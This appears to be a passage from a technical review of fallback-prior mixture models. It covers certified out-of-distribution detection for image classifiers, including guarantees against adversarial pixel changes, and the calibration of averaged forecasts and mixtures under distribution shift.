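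On ImageNet, the base model's NLL rose with $D$ but never exceeded the fallback's. The mixture still did better than either, which can happen when the two fail on different inputs. Suppose a model with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on three images and 0.001 on a fourth. Its average NLL is 1.81, compared with 2.30 for a uniform prior, but an equal mixture of the two scores 1.27. Ziomek and colleagues' comparison seems to use the base model after TrustMix has rescaled its scores. The unmodified ViT had a slightly better NLL than TrustMix, at 3.25 compared with 3.28.

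### Why averaging probabilities did worse

As an ablation, Ziomek and colleagues built a version of TrustMix that averages the base model's temperature-scaled class probabilities with a uniform prior. This is directly relevant to the design of a mixture with type 0, because exact marginalisation also averages probabilities. The table compares this version's ECE and NLL with those of temperature scaling alone, for the ViT on ImageNet.

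| Method | Familiar images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| TrustMix, mixing scores | 0.018 / 0.74 | 0.021 / 3.28 |
| TrustMix, averaging probabilities | 0.035 / 0.79 | 0.104 / 3.27 |
| Temperature scaling alone | 0.034 / 0.79 | 0.101 / 3.27 |

Ziomek and colleagues conclude that mixing scores gives the method useful flexibility. But the version that averages probabilities performed almost exactly like temperature scaling alone, which suggests that its gate kept trust close to 1 and hardly used the fallback. A uniform prior over 1,000 classes gives the true class a probability of 0.001. A well-scaled network seldom does worse than that on a familiar image, so lowering trust would have helped little on the validation set. If the gate did keep trust close to 1, the ablation shows that it cannot learn when to fall back from familiar data, but provides little evidence of how exact averaging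 would perform with good weights.

The score-mixing version also did better on familiar images, where a fallback should rarely matter. Part of its advantage is probably a more flexible form of recalibration, because its variance correction compresses extreme scores. The ablation changed the fallback as well as the mixing method, but the default fallback is probably close to uniform anyway, because ImageNet's classes are nearly balanced.

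The kind of shift also matters. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging probabilities is correct when one of several alternative cases applies, while shrinking the log-odds is correct when a source exaggerates them by a constant factor. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and the network's scores still contain some information about it, so this case is closer to exaggerated scores than to an input of no known type. None of these classification tests included images from new classes, which type 0 would describe better.

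Outside TrustMix, *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports a similar advantage for averaging scores. In ensembles of two to eight networks, some using sound and others video, averaging scores always gave higher accuracy than averaging probabilities. Calibrating the networks first narrowed the gap, so poor calibration explains part of it.

But *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that averaging probabilities consistently lowers confidence. This improves calibration when the individual networks are overconfident, but typically worsens it when they are already well calibrated. A mixture with type 0 therefore has to keep $w_0$ close to zero on familiar inputs, or its predictions will be underconfident even when its experts are well calibrated.

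If a model has several experts, the order of calibration and averaging may also matter. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this in ensembles of three image classifiers. Calibrating each network before averaging gave better calibration under distribution shift than calibrating the average did, though calibrating the average often worked better on familiar images. They also found that adding texture images to the calibration data often made ensembles worse, although it had helped single models.

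## What can be guaranteed far from the data, and against an attacker?

TrustMix's trust tends to zero as its deviation signal grows, but that result does not show how far from the data an input must be for the prediction to be safely close to the prior. Meinke and Hein (2019) had already proved a result that gives such a distance, in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, for a model very close to a mixture with type 0. Later work extended such guarantees to inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to fool the model.

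### One expert, a uniform fallback and two densities

Meinke and Hein combine an ordinary classifier for familiar inputs with a uniform prediction over the $K$ classes for everything else:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q_1(x)\,p_1(y \mid x) + \lambda\,q_0(x)/K}{q_1(x) + \lambda\,q_0(x)}$$

Here $q_1$ is the density of familiar inputs, $q_0$ is the density of unfamiliar ones, and $\lambda = \pi_0/\pi_1$ is the ratio of their type priors. This is the type 0 formula with a single expert. The experiments use $\lambda = 1$, which assumes that half of all inputs are unfamiliar. The fallback adds the same amount to every class, so it never changes which class ranks first.

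Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians over the pixels:

$$q_1(x) = \sum_k \alpha_k\,e^{-d(x,\mu_k)^2/2\sigma_k^2}, \qquad q_0(x) = \sum_l \beta_l\,e^{-d(x,\nu_l)^2/2\theta_l^2}$$

The distance $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance based on the covariance of the training images. More powerful density models, such as normalising flows, can give densities that are too high far from the data, and there is no direct way to control them there. Training fits the classifier and both densities together by maximum likelihood. The stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small natural images.

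### Why the confidence has to fall

The proof begins by assuming the worst about the classifier. Its probability for a class cannot exceed 1, so replacing $p_1(y \mid x)$ with 1 gives an upper limit on the combined prediction. With $r(x) = q_1(x)/q_0(x)$,

$$p(y \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1+K\,r(x)/\lambda}{1+r(x)/\lambda} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{(K-1)\,r(x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

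The classifier no longer appears in this limit, so the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data cannot affect it. We still need to show that $r$ tends to zero.

If each density is one Gaussian and both have the same centre, $r$ is proportional to $e^{-(d^2/2)(1/\sigma^2-1/\theta^2)}$. This tends to zero as $d$ grows only if $\theta$ is larger than $\sigma$, so that the density of unfamiliar inputs falls off more slowly than the density of familiar ones. Meinke and Hein enforce this during training by keeping every $\theta_l$ at least twice the largest $\sigma_k$.

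For full mixtures, the theorem states that no class gets a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$ once the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input $x^*$ is at least

$$d(x^*,\mu) + d(\mu,\nu)\left[\frac{2}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right] + \theta\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta}\log\left(\frac{K-1}{\epsilon\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sum_k\alpha_k}{\beta}\right)}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\theta^2}{\sigma^2}-1$$

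Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ belong to the familiar component closest to $x$ relative to its width, and $\nu$, $\theta$ and $\beta$ belong to one component of $q_0$. The first two terms account for the distances from the training input to the two centres. The third is the distance over which the ratio still has to fall. The published theorem omits the 2 under the root, although its proof gives one.

A one-dimensional example has three diagnoses and $\lambda = 1$. Familiar inputs and $q_0$ both have mean 0, but familiar inputs have standard deviation 1 and $q_0$ has standard deviation 2. The ratio is then $r(x) = 2e^{-3x^2/8}$.

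| Distance from 0 | Ratio $r$ | Weight $w_0$ | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.337 |

With a training input at 0 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives a distance of 4.0, which agrees with the last row. If the missing 2 were not restored, the formula would give 2.8, where the confidence can still be 18% above $1/3$ instead of 1%.

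If $q_0$ had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, its weight at a distance of 4 would be less than one in ten billion, and the model would rely almost entirely on its classifier. If both densities had a standard deviation of 1 and $q_0$ were centred on 3, the model would fall back on the prior far to the right but rely almost entirely on the classifier far to the left. A linear output for "unknown" also fails on one side.

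### A limit for a whole ball

The second result limits the confidence for every input within distance $R$ of a point $x_0$. It uses the first limit above, with $r$ replaced by

$$b = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\,e^{-\max\{d(x_0,\mu_k)-R,\,0\}^2/2\sigma_k^2}}{\sum_l \beta_l\,e^{-(d(x_0,\nu_l)+R)^2/2\theta_l^2}}$$

The numerator is calculated as if the input had moved a distance $R$ towards every familiar centre, and the denominator as if it had also moved $R$ away from every centre of $q_0$. A single input usually cannot do both, so the limit is cautious. In the one-dimensional example, the limit for a ball of radius 1 around 5 is 0.371, while the highest confidence in that ball is 0.337.

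The same argument works with several experts and any fallback prior. However extreme the experts' predictions are, the predicted probability of each class differs from $p_0(y)$ by at most $1-w_0(x)$. This guarantees only that the model's prediction far from the data will be close to the prior, so if the prior gives "healthy" a probability of 0.9, the model will be confident there.

A regressor needs a stronger condition because an expert's mean can grow without limit. With these Gaussian densities, the experts' total weight shrinks roughly as $e^{-cd^2}$ for some positive $c$. This is fast enough to cancel the linear growth of a ReLU network's output, so the mixture's mean and variance also return to those of the prior.

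### The 2019 experiments

Meinke and Hein drew 200 images of random noise for each of five datasets. Around each image they found the largest ball in which their model's confidence provably stays within 10% of an even split, which for ten classes means at most 0.11. They then tested ten methods by searching each ball for the image that each method rated most familiar. The table shows AUROCs in per cent for models trained on CIFAR-10. ACET, a competing method, trains a network to have low confidence on outliers that an attacker has altered.

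| Method | Plain noise | Altered noise | CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.8 | 0.0 | 87.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100.0 | 0.0 | 82.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8 | 0.0 | 95.3 |
| ACET | 100.0 | 99.9 | 86.9 |
| Meinke and Hein | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.2 |

Three of the methods recognised plain noise almost perfectly but failed completely once the search had altered it. The test favours the new model, since the model's guarantee determined the size of the balls, but it does show that good results on unaltered noise are weak evidence of how a method performs in the worst case nearby. The guarantee barely reduced accuracy, with an error rate of 5.8% against 5.6% for the ordinary network. But the model's confidence was below 0.11 on 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so it treated some familiar images as almost completely unfamiliar.

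On CIFAR-100 images, the model did slightly worse than outlier exposure, which trains on the same stand-ins but has no densities. The densities therefore seem to add nothing for natural images. Much of the problem is that a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose each density is a single Gaussian, with the same centre and $\theta = 2\sigma$. At the centre, $q_1$ is larger than $q_0$ by a factor of $2^{3072}$. Type 0 takes over only at about 1.36 times a familiar input's typical distance from the centre, and it has practically no weight much closer in. An unfamiliar photograph can easily lie inside that distance. Pixel values also have a fixed range, so no valid image is arbitrarily far away.

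### Certifying small changes to unfamiliar images

An attacker can change every pixel of a natural photograph by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change will be hardly visible. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tried to convert the 2019 guarantee to cover such changes. The ball it covers had to contain every combination of pixel changes, which made the ball so large that the guarantee was useless even for random noise.

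They used interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit of a network could take. Suppose a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its value must lie between $2(0.4) - 0.3 = 0.5$ and $2(0.6) - 0.1 = 1.1$. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the confidence that holds for every allowed change to the image. The limit can be loose because the calculation lets all units reach their worst values together, even when no single image could cause that. Training therefore has to make the limit itself low on the outliers.

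This worked very well where familiar and unfamiliar images differ clearly. A classifier of house numbers kept an accuracy of 96.3%, and its AUROC against three sets of natural images was guaranteed to be at least 97%, even if every unfamiliar image was altered in the worst possible way by up to 0.03 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, enforcing the limit on all the outliers lowered the ordinary AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 92.9% to 70.0%. The outliers still included objects from CIFAR-10's own classes, so the network could satisfy the limit on them only by losing confidence in familiar images too.

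### A separate certified gate

The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks was only about 90%, because interval bounds become loose in deep networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this by certifying only the gate. Their model, ProoD, again mixes a classifier with a uniform fallback, but a small separate network estimates the probability $1-w_0(x)$ that an input is familiar. For any image $x'$ within the allowed change,

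$$p(y \mid x') \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'}\bigl(1-w_0(x')\bigr)$$

If the interval upper bound on the gate's output is 0.2 and there are ten classes, no class can get a probability above 0.28, whatever network is used as the classifier. The weights in the gate's last layer are all negative, which also makes the prediction approach $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes far from the data in almost every direction.

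The gate trains on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so its prior probability that an input is familiar needs correcting afterwards. For CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues added 3 to the gate's log-odds that an input is familiar, which lowers the assumed share of unfamiliar inputs from half to 4.7%. They did not learn this constant from data, because training would raise it until the guarantee disappeared.

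The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images and pixel changes of up to 0.01. "Attacked" is the AUROC after the strongest attacks the team found.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0 | 93.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 2020 method | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD's gate alone | – | 72.6 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
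| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

ProoD is as accurate as an ordinary network, and the small gap between its last two figures shows that the interval bounds are tight. An attacker can reduce the AUROC of an unprotected model to zero, so a guaranteed 53% is an improvement, though it is close to the 50% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUROC is lower, at about 20% when the unfamiliar images are house numbers. For a model trained on higher-resolution photographs of animals, it is between 57% and 67% when the unfamiliar images are flowers, aircraft or cars.

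These figures don't provide a safe rejection rule, because at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, neither ProoD nor any other method of the time could guarantee to reject a useful share of altered unfamiliar ones. The gate also estimates $w_0$ poorly on unaltered images, where its AUROC is 72.6%. On those images, ProoD detects unfamiliar inputs mostly through its classifier, which learns to spread its probabilities on outliers. The fallback matters mainly when an attacker has fooled that classifier. If the fallback prior were base rates, the classifier and the fallback would both have to use them.

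*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) keeps ProoD's gate and puts a denoising network in front of its classifier. With both systems retrained on the same architecture, this raised the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 from 64.6% to 71.7%. The guarantee against pixel changes did not improve. The paper also reports a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% for changes limited by their total size, but this doesn't seem to be a true worst-case figure, because the calculation gives a score of zero to every image whose confidence, averaged over noisy copies, is 50% or less, and covers a different size of change for each of the others.

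### Two ways to attack a fallback

An attacker can make an unfamiliar input look familiar, which lowers $w_0$ and restores the expert's overconfident prediction. An attacker can also make a familiar input look unfamiliar, which raises $w_0$ and replaces a good prediction with the prior. If the system sends unfamiliar inputs to a person, the second attack can also flood that person with routine cases.

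Meinke and Hein, Bitterwolf and colleagues, and Meinke and colleagues guarantee protection only against the first attack. ProoD omits protection against the second by design, partly because protecting familiar inputs usually lowers accuracy. Protection against the first attack can also make the second easier. Franco and colleagues tested ATOM, an uncertified method that trains an extra "unknown" output on altered outliers. It classified 92.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none after an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255, because these slight changes triggered the "unknown" output.

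An attacker can make a detector without special protection mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones, or unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured this for softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the AUROC was 27.9% when the attack altered familiar images and 3.8% when it altered unfamiliar ones. Their defence scores 25 noisy copies of each image, takes the median and rewards scores that vary little. It raised the two figures to 52.3% and 52.7%. These results are experimental, with no certificate, and the attacks followed the gradients of the original score, so an attack aimed at the defence itself might be more effective. Meinke and colleagues had already found that two earlier uncertified defences were much weaker than their published results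 suggested.

### Certificates in 2026

Certified methods from 2026 mostly protect against one kind of error and accept another. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that a system refuses every altered input that would fool its classifier, up to a fixed size of change, but the system also refuses some ordinary inputs. The guarantee prevents wrong answers on these altered inputs but does not stop an attacker who wants to disrupt the service by causing refusals.

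*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from the inputs they receive. Its certificate limits false alarms on familiar inputs even when an attacker controls the unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch unfamiliar inputs. In a test, the attacker moved each unfamiliar input part of the way towards its nearest familiar example in feature space. False alarms stayed at about 5%, as guaranteed, but the share of unfamiliar inputs detected fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the inputs moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% when they moved three-quarters of the way.

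A gate whose output can change only slowly as its input changes could limit both attacks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Such a network can certify a prediction in a single run. Most standard networks also have such a limit, but its value after training is unknown.

Suppose the largest allowed attack can change the log-odds of type 0 by at most 1. Then $w_0$ would stay below 0.053 for a familiar X-ray that starts at 0.02, and above 0.87 for an unfamiliar one that starts at 0.95. The expert would need its own protection, because an attacker could still change its diagnosis. The limit also requires the two X-rays to be at least 6.8 times as far apart as the largest allowed attack, because their log-odds differ by 6.8. Nobody seems to have tested a mixture with this kind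 of gate and a fallback prior.

### Detection is impossible without assumptions

A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also matters when there is no attacker. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study learners that receive only familiar examples. They prove that such a learner can be unable to recognise unfamiliar inputs with an error as small as desired, even when the two kinds of input never overlap and however many examples it receives. Any finite set of examples leaves spaces between them where unfamiliar inputs could lie.

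This changes if the learner knows a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar examples lie at 1.0, 1.4 and 2.1, and no unfamiliar input can be within 0.5 of a familiar one. An input at 1.7 must be familiar, because it is only 0.3 from the example at 1.4. Without the known minimum distance, it could be either. The learner accepts every input that must be familiar under these assumptions and rejects the rest, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects familiar inputs less often as it sees more examples.

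The table shows which assumptions are enough. In the middle column, the number of examples needed can depend on the data. In the last column, one number must work for every case the assumptions allow.

| Assumption | Learnable with enough examples? | With one fixed number? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Known minimum gap | Yes | If familiar inputs lie within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and a limit on how abruptly one density changes | Yes | If familiar inputs lie within a known diameter |
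| No overlap, and a convex familiar region | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, a convex familiar region, and familiar inputs with a density | Yes | No |

Even the positive results can require far more examples than is practical. To use a minimum gap, the learner needs examples close to nearly every place where familiar inputs occur. If that means dividing each of ten dimensions into ten intervals, there are ten billion cells to fill.

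These results concern the worst case the assumptions allow. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real datasets have helpful properties, such as a gap between the two kinds of image.

Meinke and Hein's theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it guarantees low confidence wherever $q_1$ is small compared with $q_0$, without guaranteeing that unfamiliar inputs fall there. A photograph of a new kind of animal can fall where $q_1$ is large, and the theorem then puts no limit on the classifier's confidence.

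## Are the probabilities calibrated once the model is deployed?

A model that reliably falls back on its prior far from the training data can still give probabilities that don't match how often the predicted outcomes occur in use. Even when every expert is well calibrated, the combined prediction can be miscalibrated because of how the experts are combined with the prior, or because the proportions of different inputs change after deployment.

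### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. Suppose doctors have two independent tests for a disease, and each test is positive half the time. The disease is present in 90% of patients with two positive tests, 50% of those with one, and 10% of those with none. One doctor sees only the first test and another sees only the second. They each correctly state 70% after a positive test and 30% after a negative one. When both tests are positive, any weighted average of their forecasts is 70%, but 90% of those patients have the disease.

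| Tests | First doctor | Second doctor | Average | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| One positive | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both negative | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Averaging two 70% forecasts gives 70%, even though two positive tests are stronger evidence than one. Each doctor's forecasts have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but the averaged forecast has an ECE of 0.10.

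In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended the result to forecasts of a number. Each forecast gives some probability to values below the true answer. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across cases, with a variance of 1/12. An averaged forecast gives the average of the individual forecasts' probabilities, which has a lower variance unless the forecasts always agree. True answers therefore land near the middle of the averaged forecast too often, and its intervals are too wide.

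Two forecasters from their paper show how this applies to a fallback. The answers have variance 1 around a mean that varies between cases, also with variance 1. One forecaster knows the mean in each case, and the other always predicts the overall distribution, as a fallback prior does. Both are calibrated, but if their forecasts are averaged with equal weight, the cumulative probability at the actual answer has variance 0.070 instead of the 0.083 expected from a calibrated forecast.

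Both papers correct the averaged probability by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters are estimated from past data. With both parameters at 5, the doctors' averages of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. This method remains less common than plain averaging, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

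A mixture of experts can avoid the problem because its weights depend on the input. If the weights and experts are correct, the weighted average of the experts' probabilities is the true probability of the answer. But the theorem does apply when $w_0$ stays at a fixed positive value on familiar inputs. If an expert correctly gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the base rate is 0.5 and $w_0$ is always 0.1, the model gives 0.86 and 0.14. A beta curve fitted on familiar data could correct this, but it would also make the fallback probabilities more extreme. In the doctors' example, the curve would turn a fallback probability of 0.7 into 0.90.

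### When the mix of inputs changes

In *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) ask whether calibrated experts make a calibrated mixture when the proportions of inputs change. That depends on whether the router picks one expert for each input (hard routing) or blends several (soft routing).

With hard routing, the router picks one expert for each input, and the model outputs that expert's probability. Suppose each expert is calibrated on the training cases routed to it, so that a fraction $p$ of the cases it gives probability $p$ are positive. If this still holds after deployment, the model stays calibrated, however often the router picks each expert. A hospital could then double its share of X-rays from one make of scanner without affecting calibration.

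With soft routing, different combinations of weights and expert predictions can produce the same probability. Equal weights on predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.7, and so do weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on predictions of 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose 80% of inputs with the first combination and 60% of inputs with the second are positive. If the two combinations are equally common in training, the model is calibrated at 0.7. If the first becomes nine times as common as the second after deployment, 78% of the inputs given a probability of 0.7 are positive, even though the experts haven't changed.

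For the general result, let $S$ be the full set of weights and expert predictions, $m(S)$ the frequency of positive cases for that combination, and $a(S)$ the factor by which the combination becomes more or less common after deployment. For a combined prediction $f = p$, the calibration error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[Y-f \mid f=p] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[a(S)\,(m(S)-p) \mid f=p\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[a(S) \mid f=p\bigr]}$$

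Calibration holds under every such change only if $m(S) = f$ for practically every combination. It therefore can't rely on errors in different combinations canceling out, as they did in the example. Exactly correct weights and experts satisfy this condition, but calibrating each expert separately doesn't ensure it.

Neither result covers a change in how often the outcome occurs at a given predicted probability. If an expert assigns a probability of 0.9 to X-rays from an unknown scanner, the true frequency of the outcome among all the X-rays it scores at 0.9 can fall, even with hard routing. If the gate sent those unfamiliar X-rays to type 0 as one more hard route, the model would stay calibrated as their number grew, provided that the fallback prior matched the outcome frequencies among them.

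#### Training on the hardest examples

Wong and colleagues' remedy gives more weight during training to examples on which the whole mixture does badly. In a batch with losses $L_i$, example $i$ gets the weight

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta L_j}}$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly training favours high losses. With $\eta = 1$ and losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.3, the last example gets 75% of the weight. "Robust MoE" applies these weights to the whole batch. "Robust Filtered" keeps the ordinary loss on every example and adds the weighted loss only where the experts disagree substantially or the mixture does worse than its best expert.

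They tested mixtures of four experts on images and online comments, with five random seeds. The table shows the ECE.

| Test data | Single network | Ordinary mixture | Experts calibrated separately | Robust MoE | Robust Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 images that people disagree about | 0.276 | 0.281 | 0.262 | 0.074 | 0.122 |
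| Sketches, after training on other styles | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.190 | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| Comments mentioning identity groups | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.040 |

Calibrating the experts separately barely improved calibration. Robust training improved it a great deal on the difficult subsets but sometimes lowered accuracy. When paintings were withheld from training, the ordinary mixture classified 76.7% of them correctly, compared with 69.2% for Robust MoE and 73.2% for Robust Filtered. Robust MoE also made calibration worse on CIFAR-10 as a whole.

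These results give little support to the idea that blending caused the miscalibration. The single network has no router, yet it was about as badly calibrated as the ordinary mixture. Much of the gain may come from a general reduction in overconfidence. Applying the same reweighting to a single network would test this, but the main comparison doesn't include that test.

#### How much an expert adapts to the input

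Calibration also depends on whether an expert gives everyone in its group the same prediction, as a fallback prior does. *Let the Experts Speak* (Morrill, Puli and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of expert for survival prediction, which estimates when an event such as death or sepsis will occur. A fixed expert uses the same distribution over event times for all patients. An adjustable expert stretches or shifts its distribution for each patient, and a personalised expert computes a new one from the patient's features. All the networks had the same number of parameters.

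On 40,336 patient records from a sepsis dataset, the expected calibration error (lower is better) was 0.017 for a network without experts, 0.011 with fixed experts, 0.009 with adjustable experts and 0.005 with personalised experts. On a smaller medical dataset, the errors were 0.057, 0.054, 0.048 and 0.048, in the same order. Fixed experts ranked event times best on artificial data where an individual's event time distribution depended only on which of ten groups they belonged to. These tests did not include unfamiliar patients.

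### The assumed share of unfamiliar inputs

The assumed share of type 0, $\pi_0$, can matter as much as the input. If an X-ray is ten times as likely under type 0 as under the known types, the odds that it is type 0 are ten times $\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)$. The last column shows the probability of "healthy" when the expert gives 0.99 and the fallback gives 0.5.

| Type prior $\pi_0$ | Weight $w_0$ | Combined probability |
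|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 91% | 0.54 |

Training data contain no information about $\pi_0$, the share of deployment inputs that are unfamiliar, but unlabelled inputs from deployment may. The simplest estimate uses a region that only familiar inputs reach, such as very high classifier scores. Suppose 40% of familiar validation inputs score above a threshold, but only 34% of deployment inputs do. If no unfamiliar input scores that high, familiar inputs make up 34/40 = 85% of the deployment data, so $\pi_0$ is 15%.

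If some unfamiliar inputs also score above the threshold, the estimate is too low. If one in ten does, the same figures imply a true share of 20%. The calculation therefore gives a lower limit on $\pi_0$, apart from sampling error, as long as familiar inputs look the same as before.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, developed this idea for a classifier that meets a new class after deployment while the known classes also change in frequency. Estimating each known class's share separately and subtracting the total from one leaves too small a share for the new class, because each estimate tends to be too high and the errors add up. Their method, PULSE, uses the separate estimates only to find the relative shares of the known classes. It resamples the training data to match those shares, then makes a single estimate of how much of the deployment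 data the resampled set can account for.

PULSE was tested on seven datasets of images, text and biological data, with some classes withheld from training to simulate new ones. Its estimate of the share of inputs from new classes was off by 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 7.8 on CIFAR-100 and between 4.3 and 6.1 on the others. Subtracting separate estimates gave errors of about 30 points or more on five of the seven. In the main tests, new classes made up 22% to 64% of the deployment data. An error of five points is tolerable at those levels, but it would make a true share of 1% indistinguishable from 5%. Sampling error alone is a problem for small shares. In the threshold example, a batch of 1,000 deployment inputs gives a standard error of nearly four points.

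#### Estimating the share by repeated averaging

The EM update described earlier, which repeatedly replaces $\pi_0$ with the average $w_0$, can also estimate the share when run on deployment inputs instead of training inputs. Suppose 90% of the inputs are ten times less likely under type 0 than under the known types, and the other 10% are a hundred times more likely. The estimate starts at 1%, rises to 5%, then 9%, and settles at about 10%.

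*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that EM combined with a correction for biased probabilities was the best method for known classes in earlier comparisons, and that a new method brings further gains. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, 2022) adds a Dirichlet prior to EM for cases with many combinations of class and hidden group, where the plain estimate can be unreliable.

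But EM assumes that the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, as *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) notes. For type 0, this requires an accurate $q_0$. If $q_0$ is ten times too large in the example, the likelihood ratios become 1 and 1,000 instead of 0.1 and 100. Ordinary inputs then no longer count as evidence against type 0, and the estimate rises towards 100%.

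#### When no method can work

The deployment data don't determine the share of unfamiliar inputs without further assumptions. According to Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, most methods assume irreducibility, meaning that the unfamiliar distribution doesn't contain a portion of the familiar one. Suppose a new disease makes up 20% of cases, but half of its X-rays are indistinguishable from familiar ones. The inputs then look the same as they would if the disease made up 10% of cases and all of its X-rays looked different.

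Hirose and colleagues replace irreducibility with the assumption that two features of the input are independent among unfamiliar inputs. One can then estimate the share of familiar inputs in deployment by subtracting trial shares of the familiar distribution from the deployment distribution until the features are independent in what remains. Sometimes a second share also meets this condition and must be ruled out. The method can work even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap everywhere. Its assumption is also testable on unlabelled data, whereas irreducibility is generally hard to verify.

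Most of these methods also assume that familiar types look the same after deployment as they did in training. If a dirty lens lowers the share of high scores from 40% to 34%, the threshold method estimates that 15% of inputs are unfamiliar, even though no new type has appeared.

### When falling back makes predictions worse

Consider a group of similar inputs for which an expert predicts $p_e(y)$ and the fallback predicts $p_0(y)$. Giving the fallback a weight $w_0$ lowers the expected log loss if

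$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1-w_0+w_0\,\frac{p_0(y)}{p_e(y)}\right)\right] > 0$$

where the average runs over the true answers in the group. For a very small $w_0$, this requires only that the average ratio $p_0(y)/p_e(y)$ exceed 1. For $w_0 = 1$, the fallback alone must have a lower loss than the expert. A small weight can therefore help even if the fallback is the worse predictor of the two, as Ziomek and colleagues observed with TrustMix.

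Suppose an expert always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99, and the fallback gives each of two answers 0.5. The table shows when mixing the two works better than using the expert alone.

| Weight $w_0$ | Combined probability | Mixing helps if the expert is right less than |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0.99 | 99% of the time |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 85% |

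This condition matters most for inputs that look unusual but that the expert handles well. Suppose X-rays from a new scanner are far from the training data, but the expert still classifies 95% of them correctly. Its average negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0.24. Giving the fallback a weight of 0.1 lowers the NLL to 0.20, while relying entirely on the fallback raises it to 0.69. Relying entirely on the fallback would give a lower NLL than the expert alone only if the expert were guessing on more than 28% of these X-rays and right 99% of the time on the rest.

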